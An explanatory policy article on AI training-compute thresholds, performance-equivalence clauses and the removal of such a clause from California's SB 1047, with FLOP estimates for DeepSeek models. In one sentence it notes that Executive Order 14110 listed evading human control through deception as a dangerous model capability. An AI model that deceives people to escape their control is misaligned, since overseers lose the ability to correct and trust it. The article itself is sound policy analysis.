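# Performance-equivalence clauses: extending AI compute thresholds to smaller models with the same capabilities

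## Training-compute thresholds and the capable models they miss

A performance-equivalence clause is a provision in an AI law that covers models trained with less computation than the law's threshold if they perform as well as a model at the threshold. Since 2023, several governments have placed extra duties, such as safety testing and incident reporting, on developers of the most powerful AI models. They identify these models mainly by the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, set one at 10^26. A model below the threshold is usually exempt from the extra duties, however capable it is. An early version of California's Senate Bill 1047 included an equivalence clause that would have closed this gap, but legislators removed it before passing the bill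 in 2024.

### Counting the operations

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training runs the model over trillions of tokens and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP here counts total operations, not operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a thousand such chips would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP.

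A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law applies, or is presumed to apply, to a model. Researchers usually use a separate measure, benchmarks, to judge whether a model below the threshold is as good as one above it. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, on which researchers score different models in the same way.

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate its training compute. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, set out the reasoning. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again, so four more. Hence:

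training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in a text to one another, which is small when the training texts are short.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good worked example because the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives both inputs. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a design known as mixture-of-experts), so only those 37 billion count in the calculation. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. This estimate is consistent with the 2.664 million chip-hours DeepSeek used for the main training run. Together they imply about 340 trillion operations per chip per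 second, a realistic rate for chips a generation newer than the A100.

Regulators count training compute in much the same way. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act describe two methods, one based on hardware and one on the model's architecture. One of the Commission's examples, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The Commission puts its training compute at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, the same figure the rule of six gives.

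### Why legislators chose compute

The case for legal thresholds based on training compute starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors shrink predictably as its training compute grows. Smaller errors tend to go with better performance on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more harm when someone misuses it or when it fails. Heim and Koessler, who made the fullest early case for these thresholds, concede that all of these relationships are imprecise and that compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk.

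Training compute is attractive as a threshold mostly for practical reasons. A developer can calculate it at almost no cost. Training runs that use tens of thousands of chips are planned in advance, so the developer also knows the figure roughly before training begins. A law can therefore require safeguards during the training run itself, such as protection against theft of the model. Benchmark scores are available only after training, and a developer can deliberately lower them. Cloud companies can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design. Compute also tracks spending. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold doesn't affect most startups and universities. The Commission's reason for using compute, as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and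 Meta won't sign code of practice*, is that it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that providers can estimate without much trouble.

A developer who cuts training compute to evade a threshold gets a worse model if the architecture and training method stay the same. A better method can keep a model under the threshold without making it less capable. Heim and Koessler recognized this, and classed better methods as natural progress rather than active circumvention. That seems a fair description of developers' motives, but it doesn't help a regulator much, because a model with dangerous abilities is equally dangerous whether its developers were trying to avoid a law or save electricity.

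Heim and Koessler therefore wanted to use the threshold as a first filter, and then use capability tests to determine which precautions a developer must take. This works for models above the threshold, but the filter doesn't require anyone to test the models below it.

Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, rejected the approach altogether. They called the 10^26 figure arbitrary and argued that small models can match large ones when they learn from the right data. One of their main examples is UniLSeg, a 170-million-parameter model that picks out objects in images. It scored 81.7 on a standard test where PaliGemma, a general vision-and-language model with 3 billion parameters, scored 73.4. But a specialist beating a generalist at the specialist's own task is weak evidence against thresholds meant for general-purpose models. Their other main example is image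 classifiers, which improved from 81.8% to 84.4% accuracy in less than a year while using 42% fewer operations per image. That figure doesn't measure the operations used in training. Stronger evidence has since come from general-purpose language models.

### How a model below the line catches up

Better algorithms and better data are the broadest route to matching a model's performance with less compute. The research group Epoch AI puts the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, between eleven and twelve times the figure for DeepSeek-V3, yet DeepSeek's base model beat Llama on tests of code, mathematics and multilingual ability. DeepSeek also reported that the finished chat model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison with Llama is more useful here because Meta published its model's size and data. Epoch AI had to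 infer the compute behind the two closed models largely from their benchmark scores, so it would be circular to use those estimates as evidence that models trained with very different amounts of compute can perform equally well. The method is also off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

DeepSeek's later models repeat the pattern. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro, the larger model of that generation, has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which by the rule of six comes to about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested it on nine benchmarks, some of them not public, and found it about level with GPT-5, a leading OpenAI model from eight months earlier. (On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, it was level with models only two months old.) It is hard to tell whether V4-Pro is below 10^25 FLOP, because the estimate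 is only 3% lower and omits both the training that follows the main run and the extra compute for long texts. The smaller V4-Flash, at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, is clearly below. Within months, by September 2026, DeepSeek had a successor, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes its base model as comparable to V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding. The new model has at most 16 billion active parameters and trained on 45 trillion tokens, so it used at most about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the estimate for V4-Pro.

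Work done after the main training run has also weakened the link between training compute and capability. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended leaving fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular uses, out of the count, because it usually took about 1% of the compute of the main run. They doubted that such improvements would let a model skip whole generations, and they may still be right. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI concentrated on scaling up this later stage for GPT-5, which is more capable than GPT-4.5 but used less training compute in total.

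Three further routes depend on particular techniques. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) collects estimates of how much compute each one saves.

The first is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" and the student takes on much of the teacher's ability. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten. That estimate is less well supported than it seems, because several of the cases behind it show that the student is smaller than its teacher, not that it performs equally well with a tenth of the training compute. In the one comparison they plot at equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than models trained in the ordinary way. Someone also has to train the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos describe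 a developer who trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a student that falls below the threshold. Distillation is also ordinary practice. DeepSeek-V3, for example, acquired part of its reasoning ability from another DeepSeek model, R1.

Model expansion saves less compute. A developer copies the parameters of a small trained model into part of a larger one and then continues training. Published savings range from 20% to 76%, depending on the technique. In a comparison plotted by Pistillo and Villalobos, the expanded models reached the same performance with roughly 50% less compute, and training the small model took only 1% of the total. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Many of the experiments used models like BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny by present standards, and it is not clear that the savings carry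 over to the largest models.

The remaining route is to use more computation when the model answers questions instead of when it is trained. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers from which a second procedure picks the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer can stand in for about 100 times more training compute. So a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, given a thousand times its normal computation for each answer, might perform like one trained with 10^26. In mathematics and programming, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more computation per answer can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. Every question requires the extra computation, so this is an expensive way to run a popular product, but the expense is much less of an obstacle for someone who needs only a few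 very good answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds none that attaches a duty to computation at the time of use.

A developer can also combine these routes, but most of the experiments test one technique at a time, so it is uncertain how far the savings multiply.

### Over-inclusion, under-inclusion and three repairs

A threshold is over-inclusive when it covers models that pose little of the risk the law is meant to reduce, and under-inclusive when it leaves out models that do pose it. A model below the threshold does not show under-inclusion just by matching the capabilities of one above it. If the models just above the threshold are harmless, then so are their equals below it, and the threshold was set too low. *The Closing Window* (2026) states that a training threshold can be effective only if the models that developers can train below it remain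 non-dangerous.

As methods spread, it gets harder to guarantee that a compute threshold will catch capable models. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, abilities that first appear in the leading models reach openly available models, small enough for a personal computer, in less than a year. Growing budgets also push more models over any fixed threshold. The first model above 10^26 in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A fixed threshold can therefore become both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, if many of those 200 models prove unremarkable and a few efficient models below the threshold prove highly capable.

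The simplest fix is to lower the threshold for everyone. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover DeepSeek-V3, but also many models that nobody worries about. Pistillo and Villalobos propose lowering it only for developers who use certain techniques, for example tenfold for a distilled model and by half or more for a model grown from a smaller one. This would treat equally capable models more alike. But it doesn't account for better algorithms and data, which is mostly how DeepSeek reduced its training compute, and a regulator would have to find out how each developer trained its model.

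Legislators can instead require or allow regular updates. The AI Act gives the Commission power to amend its threshold as technology changes, and Executive Order 14110 required the Secretary of Commerce to revise the American criteria. But it is hard to know whether to raise or lower a threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because less compute is needed for the same capability, and also a reason to raise it, because more small developers can build models that it covers. However often regulators revise a single number, they must trade the risk of missing capable models against the risk of covering too many small developers.

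A performance-equivalence clause keeps the compute threshold but also covers any model below it that performs as well as a model at the threshold, however it was developed. Developers planning large training runs can still apply the compute test in advance, and a capable model is no longer exempt just because it was trained with less compute. For these smaller models, though, the law loses much of what made compute attractive as a test, because coverage depends on performance, which a developer can measure only after the model exists, and on a comparison that somebody has to define.

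## The parts of a performance-equivalence clause

A law that combines a compute threshold with a performance-equivalence clause covers a model if either of two conditions holds:

training compute > T, **or** measured performance ≥ performance of a model trained with T in year Y

T is the compute threshold. The model on the far right is the reference model, the real or hypothetical model to which the model in question is compared. Y is the date anchor, the year whose training methods determine the reference model's capabilities. In the spring 2024 text of SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), T was 10^26 operations and Y was 2024.

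An equivalence clause is joined to the compute threshold by "or", so it can add models to those above T but cannot exempt any of them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that a second condition joined by "or" widens a definition, while one joined by "and" narrows it.

Drafters have to settle what the formula leaves open: which reference model to use and from what date, how to measure performance, how close and how certain the match must be, and who judges it.

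### The reference model and its date

SB 1047's reference model was hypothetical. When Heim and Koessler wrote in July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations. A hypothetical reference keeps the clause tied to the threshold, so legislators who have agreed on T don't also have to agree on how much capability is too much. However, nobody can run tests on a hypothetical model.

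A law could instead name a real model, which anyone with access could test. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023), in *Defining “Frontier AI”*, see a parallel in generic medicines, which the US Food and Drug Administration approves by comparing them with drugs already on the market. But a generic manufacturer wants to prove similarity because it earns a lighter review, whereas an AI developer would want to prove that its model is different.

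The reference can also be the best models at the time, which is how Heim and Koessler read the EU's test of matching "the most advanced" models. The standard then rises whenever a better model is released, and a model that only matches the best from two years ago is no longer equivalent.

With a hypothetical reference, the date anchor determines whether the clause compensates for better training methods. Suppose methods improve so much between 2024 and 2027 that developers need only a tenth of the compute for the same performance. If the clause refers to a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, an ordinary 2027 model trained with 10^25 FLOP matches the reference and is covered. If the clause gives no year, a court could take the reference to be a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using 2027 methods. The ordinary model would then fall well short, and the clause would cover only smaller models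 from developers far more efficient than their competitors. A fixed year avoids this, but the clause then covers more and more models as methods improve.

### The measure and the margin

A legislature can list the tests that count, or describe them in general terms and leave the details to whoever applies the law. SB 1047 took the second approach, referring to benchmarks "commonly used" to measure the general performance of leading models. That wording allows for new tests as old ones become too easy, but a developer can't be sure in advance which tests will count.

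A list is more certain but goes out of date sooner. US law makes a list hard to keep current, according to Van Arsdale and Frazier, because a federal regulation that adopts an outside standard must specify the version and does not change when the standard does. Congress can adopt future versions as well, as it did when it defined "drug" by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, including future editions. So if an outside body maintained a set of benchmarks, updates would take effect automatically only if the statute itself provided for them.

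How the scores are combined also matters. If a law required a match on every benchmark, a developer could avoid coverage by failing one, and the California Legislature's original February 2024 text of SB 1047 had a separate line to prevent that. Requiring a match on just one benchmark, whichever it was, would cover many specialized programs. An average of general tests is the natural compromise, but someone has to choose the weights.

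Heim and Koessler discuss a different measure, effective compute, which is the compute that would have been needed to reach the same performance with the methods of an earlier date. If performance always rises with compute, the equivalence condition reduces to a single comparison, and the law covers a model if its effective compute, by the methods of year Y, is at least T. They advise regulators against using effective compute for now, because researchers have no standard way to calculate it and outsiders often lack the access needed to check it.

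The margin is how far a new model can fall short of the reference model and still count as a match. If the reference model would score 80 on a test and a new model scores 78, "at least equal" excludes the new model and "similar" probably includes it. But "similar" alone excludes a model that scores 95, which SB 1047's later text covers with "similar or greater". The EU uses "equivalent". Neither law specifies a numerical margin. Some tolerance is useful because scores vary with how testers phrase their questions and because a developer might aim to finish just below the line. But a generous margin amounts to a lower threshold that the legislature never debated.

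### The standard of knowledge and the decision-maker

A clause based on what a model can do comes too late to govern how developers train it, because tests have to wait for the finished model. SB 1047 addressed this by covering a model that "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as the reference model. This standard is objective, so a developer who made no forecast could still be in breach if a reasonable developer would have predicted a match. A standard based on what the developer actually knew would be more lenient toward honest mistakes, but it would also reward developers for not forecasting their models' performance.

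SB 1047's spring text based the expectation on compute. The clause covered models trained with an amount "sufficiently large" to make such performance a reasonable expectation. Read literally, this is a second compute threshold that falls each year as methods improve. A developer would need to know only the current figure, which is much simpler than predicting benchmark scores. But the text gave no figure after the initial 10^26, so someone would have had to work out the current one.

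If the law leaves that to developers, the law can work from the first day without a large public agency, but developers have an interest in setting the figure too high, because models below it are exempt. If a regulator decides, the developer gets a definite answer, but a capable model stays outside the law until the regulator acts. The EU combines the two approaches. Providers must notify the European Commission of models that meet the test, and under Article 51 of the AI Act the Commission can also classify a model by its own decision.

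A regulator could also publish the qualifying amount of compute each year, but in the United States it would need clear authority to do so. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* considers a federal statute modeled on SB 1047's clause and concludes that developers could challenge the yearly figure in court unless the statute expressly let an agency set it. Courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute until 2024, when the Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The paper gives the example of a dispute over whether motors of one to three horsepower are "small electric motors". The Department of Energy won in 2011 because its reading was reasonable, but today it would have to persuade the court that its reading was the better one. Even an express power to set compute figures might not let an agency switch to another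 measure if compute stopped being informative.

### Rules that resemble an equivalence clause

**Dangerous abilities.** *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), since revoked, is the clearest contrast. Under its definition, a "dual-use foundation model" was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters, could be used in many contexts, and showed "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security". Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model still qualified if it could show these abilities only after easy modification, or if its developer had added safeguards to block them.

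This definition has no reference model or date anchor. It sets an absolute standard on risky tasks, whereas an equivalence clause sets a relative standard on general performance. A model that equals the reference at translation, law and mathematics but is of little use to an attacker would therefore satisfy an equivalence clause but fall outside the order's definition. A weaker model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks could meet the order's definition without satisfying the clause.

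The order used compute thresholds separately, to decide which models companies had to report on to the government. Until the Secretary of Commerce wrote detailed conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. A developer could therefore have trained a general-purpose model with 10^25 operations that met the definition and still have had nothing to report.

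SB 1047 also had a test for dangerous abilities, which applied once a model was covered. It defined a "hazardous capability" as a covered model's ability to enable mass casualties or comparable harm. The equivalence clause helped determine which developers had to look for such abilities, and their findings affected which precautions they had to take.

**Fine-tuned copies.** A fine-tuning rule covers a model because of the model it was made from. SB 1047's final text covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. It did not compare performance, and a developer who reached the same ability from scratch with the same compute would have been exempt. Some fine-tuning rules only determine who is responsible. Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* describes a June 2024 amendment that shifted responsibility to whoever did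 the fine-tuning once they used more than 25% of the original training compute, which is 2.5 × 10^25 operations for an original trained with 10^26.

**Distilled models.** A distillation rule also depends on ancestry, but it can include a parity test. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models, defined distillation as using a larger model to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". The larger model is the reference, an existing model that its developer can test. The rule would not have covered an equally capable small model trained on ordinary data. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment has removed the rule.

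**A power to change the number.** A regulator who can lower T can bring efficient models within the law without an equivalence clause, but has to keep acting. Van Arsdale and Frazier report that US agencies take from six months to more than four years to make a rule, and that the Food and Drug Administration estimates its own average at three and a half years. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts that the Clinton administration had to revise the figure repeatedly as ordinary computers overtook it, and that the measure eventually became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective for several years. An equivalence clause adjusts automatically, but it lacks the publicity and certainty of a revised number because nobody announces the adjustment.

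### Three invented models

Suppose a law from 2024 sets T at 10^26 FLOP, and three developers finish models in 2026.

- The *efficient general model* used 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. It does slightly better on general tests than a 10^26 model from 2024 would have done, but it is well behind the best models of 2026.
- The *narrow biology model* used 2 × 10^23 FLOP, almost all of it on DNA and protein sequences. It designs proteins better than any general model and can do nothing else.
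- The *badly trained model* used 2 × 10^26 FLOP on faulty data and performs like an ordinary model trained with a hundredth of that.

| The law covers a model with… | Efficient general | Narrow biology | Badly trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| compute above 10^26 | no | no | yes |
| compute above 10^26, or the general performance of a 2024 model at 10^26 | yes | no | yes |
| compute above 10^26, or the general performance of the best current models | no | no | yes |
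| compute above 10^26, or the performance of a 2024 model at 10^26 on any one benchmark | yes | yes | yes |
| compute above 10^26, and the general performance of a 2024 model at 10^26 | no | no | no |
| compute above 10^26, or above 10^23 on mainly biological data (the 2023 order) | no | yes | yes |

The date anchor makes the clause cover the efficient general model, the case it exists for, but the standard of knowledge could still exclude that model. If the test is what a developer could reasonably expect from 10^25 FLOP, and this developer's success surprised everyone, its lawyers can argue that nobody could have expected it. Wording that refers to the finished model's performance removes that argument, but it can only be applied once the model exists.

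No sensible equivalence clause covers the narrow biology model. A clause that applied to any model matching general models on a single benchmark would cover it, but it would also cover chess programs and image tools like UniLSeg, which beat general models at one task and aren't a safety concern. A separate compute threshold for biology models is more precise. Heim and Koessler are unsure about this option because specialized biology tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so a threshold low enough to be useful would cover many developers. Data quality also matters more for these tools, and there is little research on how their abilities grow with compute. A trigger based on dangerous abilities fits the problem better, provided that it isn't limited to general-purpose models. The 2023 order's definition was limited in that way, so it would have excluded this model.

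The badly trained model is above T, so the law covers it whatever the equivalence clause says. Replacing "or" with "and" would exempt it, but the law would also stop covering the efficient general model. The usual remedy is a separate exemption. SB 1047's spring text exempted a model if it would score lower on every relevant benchmark than some model outside the law that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, and if it had no greater general capability than that model. This is also an equivalence test, but it exempts models instead of covering them, and its reference is a weak, real model. Developers don't plan to train bad models, though, so this one would probably have claimed the exemption only after training, when it had already taken the precautions. Article 52 of the AI Act lets a provider argue that its model, despite meeting the test, exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the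 provider must prove this and the Commission can reject the argument.

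## California's SB 1047 and the removal of its equivalence clause

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, with an equivalence clause already in it. He rewrote the clause in March, the Senate passed the bill with it in May, and on June 5 he took it out. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, a legislative history, lists twelve versions of the text from introduction to final passage. The main test for a "covered model" changed as follows:

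| Version (2024) | Compute test | Equivalence clause | Cost test |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 7, as introduced | above 10^26 operations "in 2024" | similar benchmark performance, or similar general capability despite a shortfall on one benchmark | none |
| March 20 | above 10^26 operations "in 2024" | general performance similar to or greater than that of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024 | none |
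| April and May, as the Senate passed it | above 10^26 operations | as in March | none |
| June 5 | above 10^26 operations | none | also above $100 million |
| August, as passed | above 10^26 operations until 2027, then a figure set by a state agency | none | also above $100 million |

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis of the March version, a developer had to meet several requirements before training a covered model, unless it could rule out hazardous capabilities. It had to protect the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a detailed safety protocol. Developers of models outside the definition had none of these duties. The state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, and up to 30% for later violations.

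### The clause from February to May

The February text of SB 1047 covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or one that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on common benchmarks. Industry best practices and standard-setting organizations were to determine which benchmarks counted.

The drafting was loose. The words "in 2024" were part of the compute test, so on a literal reading a model trained with the same compute in 2025 didn't meet it. The equivalence clause didn't specify what a model's performance had to be similar to. The natural reading is that the comparison was with a model that met the compute test, which would make 2024 the reference year, but only by implication.

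A separate paragraph in the first version of the bill covered a model with "capability below the relevant threshold on a specific benchmark" if it was "of otherwise similar general capability". But the definition set no scores, so the "relevant threshold" was undefined, and it gave no way to measure general capability apart from the benchmarks.

Wiener's amendments of March 20 fixed some of this. The new clause made the date explicit, covering a model trained with enough compute that a developer could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" to that of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. It also required benchmarks used to measure "general performance". That probably explains why the amendments dropped the paragraph about a single benchmark, since a model that is weak on one test can still match the reference model overall.

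The March wording also dropped the February text's reference to best practices and standard-setting organizations, which had at least vaguely indicated who would determine the benchmarks. Within two weeks, the Judiciary Committee's staff complained that the definition "suffers from a lack of clarity" and asked who would make that decision.

According to the same analysis, the clause was a response to concerns that 10^26 would soon be too high as training became more efficient. The staff also noticed that the drafters had left "in 2024" in the compute test by mistake, and Wiener agreed to remove it. In the California Legislature's text of April 16, the year appears only in the equivalence clause. The Senate passed the bill in that form on May 21, 32 to 1.

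During these months, an exemption limited the burden the clause would place on small developers. A developer could claim it by comparing its model with a weak model outside the law, as described above, or with any model that already had an exemption, so exemptions could build on one another. Suppose a startup in 2027 trained a model that matched the 2024 reference. The clause would have covered that model, but if another company had by then obtained an exemption for a stronger one, the startup could have pointed to it, filed a certificate under penalty of perjury, and avoided most of the duties. If nobody had been able to show that a stronger model was safe, the startup would have had to do more work, as a safety law should require.

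### June 5: a cost floor in place of the clause

The California Legislature's June 5 text struck out the equivalence clause, which had been an alternative to the compute test, and added a cost condition to that test. To be covered, a model now had to both use more than 10^26 operations and have compute costs above $100 million.

The cost test used the developer's reasonable assessment of average market prices for cloud computing rather than its actual spending, so a company could not stay under the cost threshold by running its own chips cheaply. From 2026, the threshold would also rise with inflation.

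Because the price of computation falls over time, the floor worked as a compute threshold that moves upward:

compute needed for coverage = the larger of 10^26 and ($100 million ÷ market price per operation)

Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. At that price, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test was already harder to meet than the compute test. A developer could use about 2.9 × 10^26 operations without being covered if the price halved, and about 1.4 × 10^27 if it fell to a tenth.

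The amendment therefore reversed the direction in which coverage would change. The equivalence clause would have brought more models under the law as training methods improved, whereas the cost floor would exempt larger models as chips became cheaper. Better training methods would also make those exempt models more capable.

### The reasons on record

Wiener announced the cost floor at a public event shortly before the amendment. He said that "we're not looking to cover folks who are creating smaller models" and that he wanted the bill to be "light touch" (Transformer, *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*, 2024). Ari Kagan, who spoke for one of the bill's sponsors, said the definition was aimed at a very small number of companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. After the amendment, Wiener said at a committee hearing that the bill "is not about smaller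 AI models" and that the $100 million figure would stay, according to the transcript published by CalMatters.

In February, Wiener's press release *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) said that the duties did not apply to startups "developing less potent models". An equivalence clause is consistent with that promise, because it covers only startups whose models are very potent. By June, Wiener was promising to exempt smaller models, not just less potent ones. An equivalence clause conflicts with this later promise, because it could cover a small model that was potent enough.

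These statements explain why Wiener added the cost floor, but they don't directly explain why he deleted the equivalence clause. Transformer's account of the announcement describes a cost test added to the 10^26 test and doesn't mention the clause. No committee analyzed the deletion at the time, because Wiener made it as an author's amendment before any Assembly committee had heard the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), prepared for a June 18 hearing, mainly explains the committee's own amendments.

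The most direct link between criticism of the clause and its removal comes from MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation. Its *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that the words "similar or greater performance" had raised concerns that the law would in time "ensnare" smaller models, and that Wiener amended the bill to address this and the worry that many models would soon pass 10^26. This fits his public remarks, but it is an outsider's account of his motives. Part of the concern was also out of date, because it was about models with similar general capability that did worse on individual benchmarks, which closely matches the February paragraph that Wiener had already removed.

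Other explanations are plausible but rest on inference:

- **Clarity.** A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce had told the Senate Judiciary Committee that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice. The committee's staff partly agreed, and Wiener promised to make it clearer. Deleting the clause certainly did that, but he could have kept it and named the benchmarks or the body that would choose them.
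- **Pressure from opponents.** Transformer names TechNet, a technology trade association, the AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM back, and partners at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as opponents of the bill. Their opposition is a matter of record, but its effect on this particular clause is not. Open-source developers' best-documented complaints concerned other provisions, mainly the duty to be able to shut models down and liability for what other people did with a model after modifying it.
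- **Consistency.** The clause and the cost floor could not usefully exist side by side. If the clause had remained an alternative to the floor, it would have covered some models that cost a few million dollars to train, and Wiener had just promised not to do that. If the floor had applied to the clause as well, the clause would have covered almost nothing, because at 2024 prices hardly any model could cost more than $100 million and still use fewer than 10^26 operations.

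The point about consistency seems the strongest of the three. Once Wiener decided to guarantee that no model costing under $100 million would be covered, he had to drop the clause, whatever he thought of its wording. The guarantee was also easy to explain to the public. A startup founder knows whether the company is about to spend $100 million on computation without having to interpret benchmarks.

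### Objections from the bill's supporters

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supported the bill, called the change "The Big Flip". He objected mainly to replacing "or" with "and". He argued that the earlier text would have become stricter as training methods improved, while the new one would become weaker every year. He expected the market price of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million before the end of 2024, after which the 10^26 figure would no longer matter. He also thought the exemption had already dealt with the risk of covering harmless models, and that critics had misrepresented it.

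He conceded that the practical effect might be small. The largest developers would soon spend far more than $100 million on a model, so anyone who spent less would probably be following a path that a covered developer had already tested. He also saw a political benefit, because nobody could now honestly claim the bill would burden academics or small businesses.

Some readers who replied to him were less troubled. They thought the first model with a truly dangerous ability would probably be very expensive, so the bill would cover its developer. The danger would then become known before cheaper models caught up, which would give the government time to respond. They allowed for exceptions, such as a sudden jump in algorithmic efficiency, and one accepted that dangerous models might cost less than $100 million in the long run.

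Who is right depends on how long cheaper models take to catch up, and the evidence since then favors Mowshowitz. The CAISI and Epoch AI findings described above both suggest a lag of less than a year. A legislature could conceivably amend a cost floor in that time, but it would have to notice the danger, agree on a response and pass it almost at once. An equivalence clause already in force would make that amendment unnecessary.

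Mowshowitz continued to support the bill after it was amended, concluding in his later *Guide to SB 1047* that it was "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get".

### A number that the state could revise

Two weeks after the clause was removed, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the problem it had addressed. Committee staff wrote that with better data and architectures, it was "not unthinkable" that a model trained with 10^25 operations would one day be capable of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. They also considered the opposite possibility, that models trained with 10^26 operations would prove harmless and testing them would waste the regulator's time. The committee's solution was to let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, revise the compute threshold starting in 2027.

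Letting a regulator change the threshold was in one respect better than an equivalence clause, because the regulator could also raise the threshold to exclude models, while an equivalence clause can only add them.

The same committee abolished the exemption. Its staff argued that the bill rested on the assumption that models above a certain amount of compute are inherently risky, so it made little sense to excuse some of them entirely. The Chamber of Commerce had also objected that developers had to judge a model's safety before the model existed. But the exemption had made the equivalence clause tolerable for small developers. If the clause had survived until then, a startup whose model matched one several years old would have faced the full set of duties, with no way to show that stronger models had already proved safe. Anyone restoring the clause after June would have needed to restore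 the exemption too.

In August Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* (2024), written for one of the bill's sponsors, explains that stakeholders had worried about the overhead of a new body. The existing Government Operations Agency took over the power to revise the compute threshold. Under the California Legislature's final text, the threshold stayed at 10^26 until the agency adopted a new one. The cost test now used prices at the start of training, so a developer could determine whether a model met it before the run began.

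The bill's provisions on the agency required it to update the compute threshold by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, so that the definition of a covered model reflected technological developments and applied to models posing a significant risk of critical harm. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve each change. The agency could revise the thresholds for newly trained and fine-tuned models, but nothing in these provisions let it add a performance test. It also had to consider how much compute developers had used for covered models that were likely to cause harm. The provisions did not require it to consider dangerous models outside the definition, although it could presumably have considered them as technological developments.

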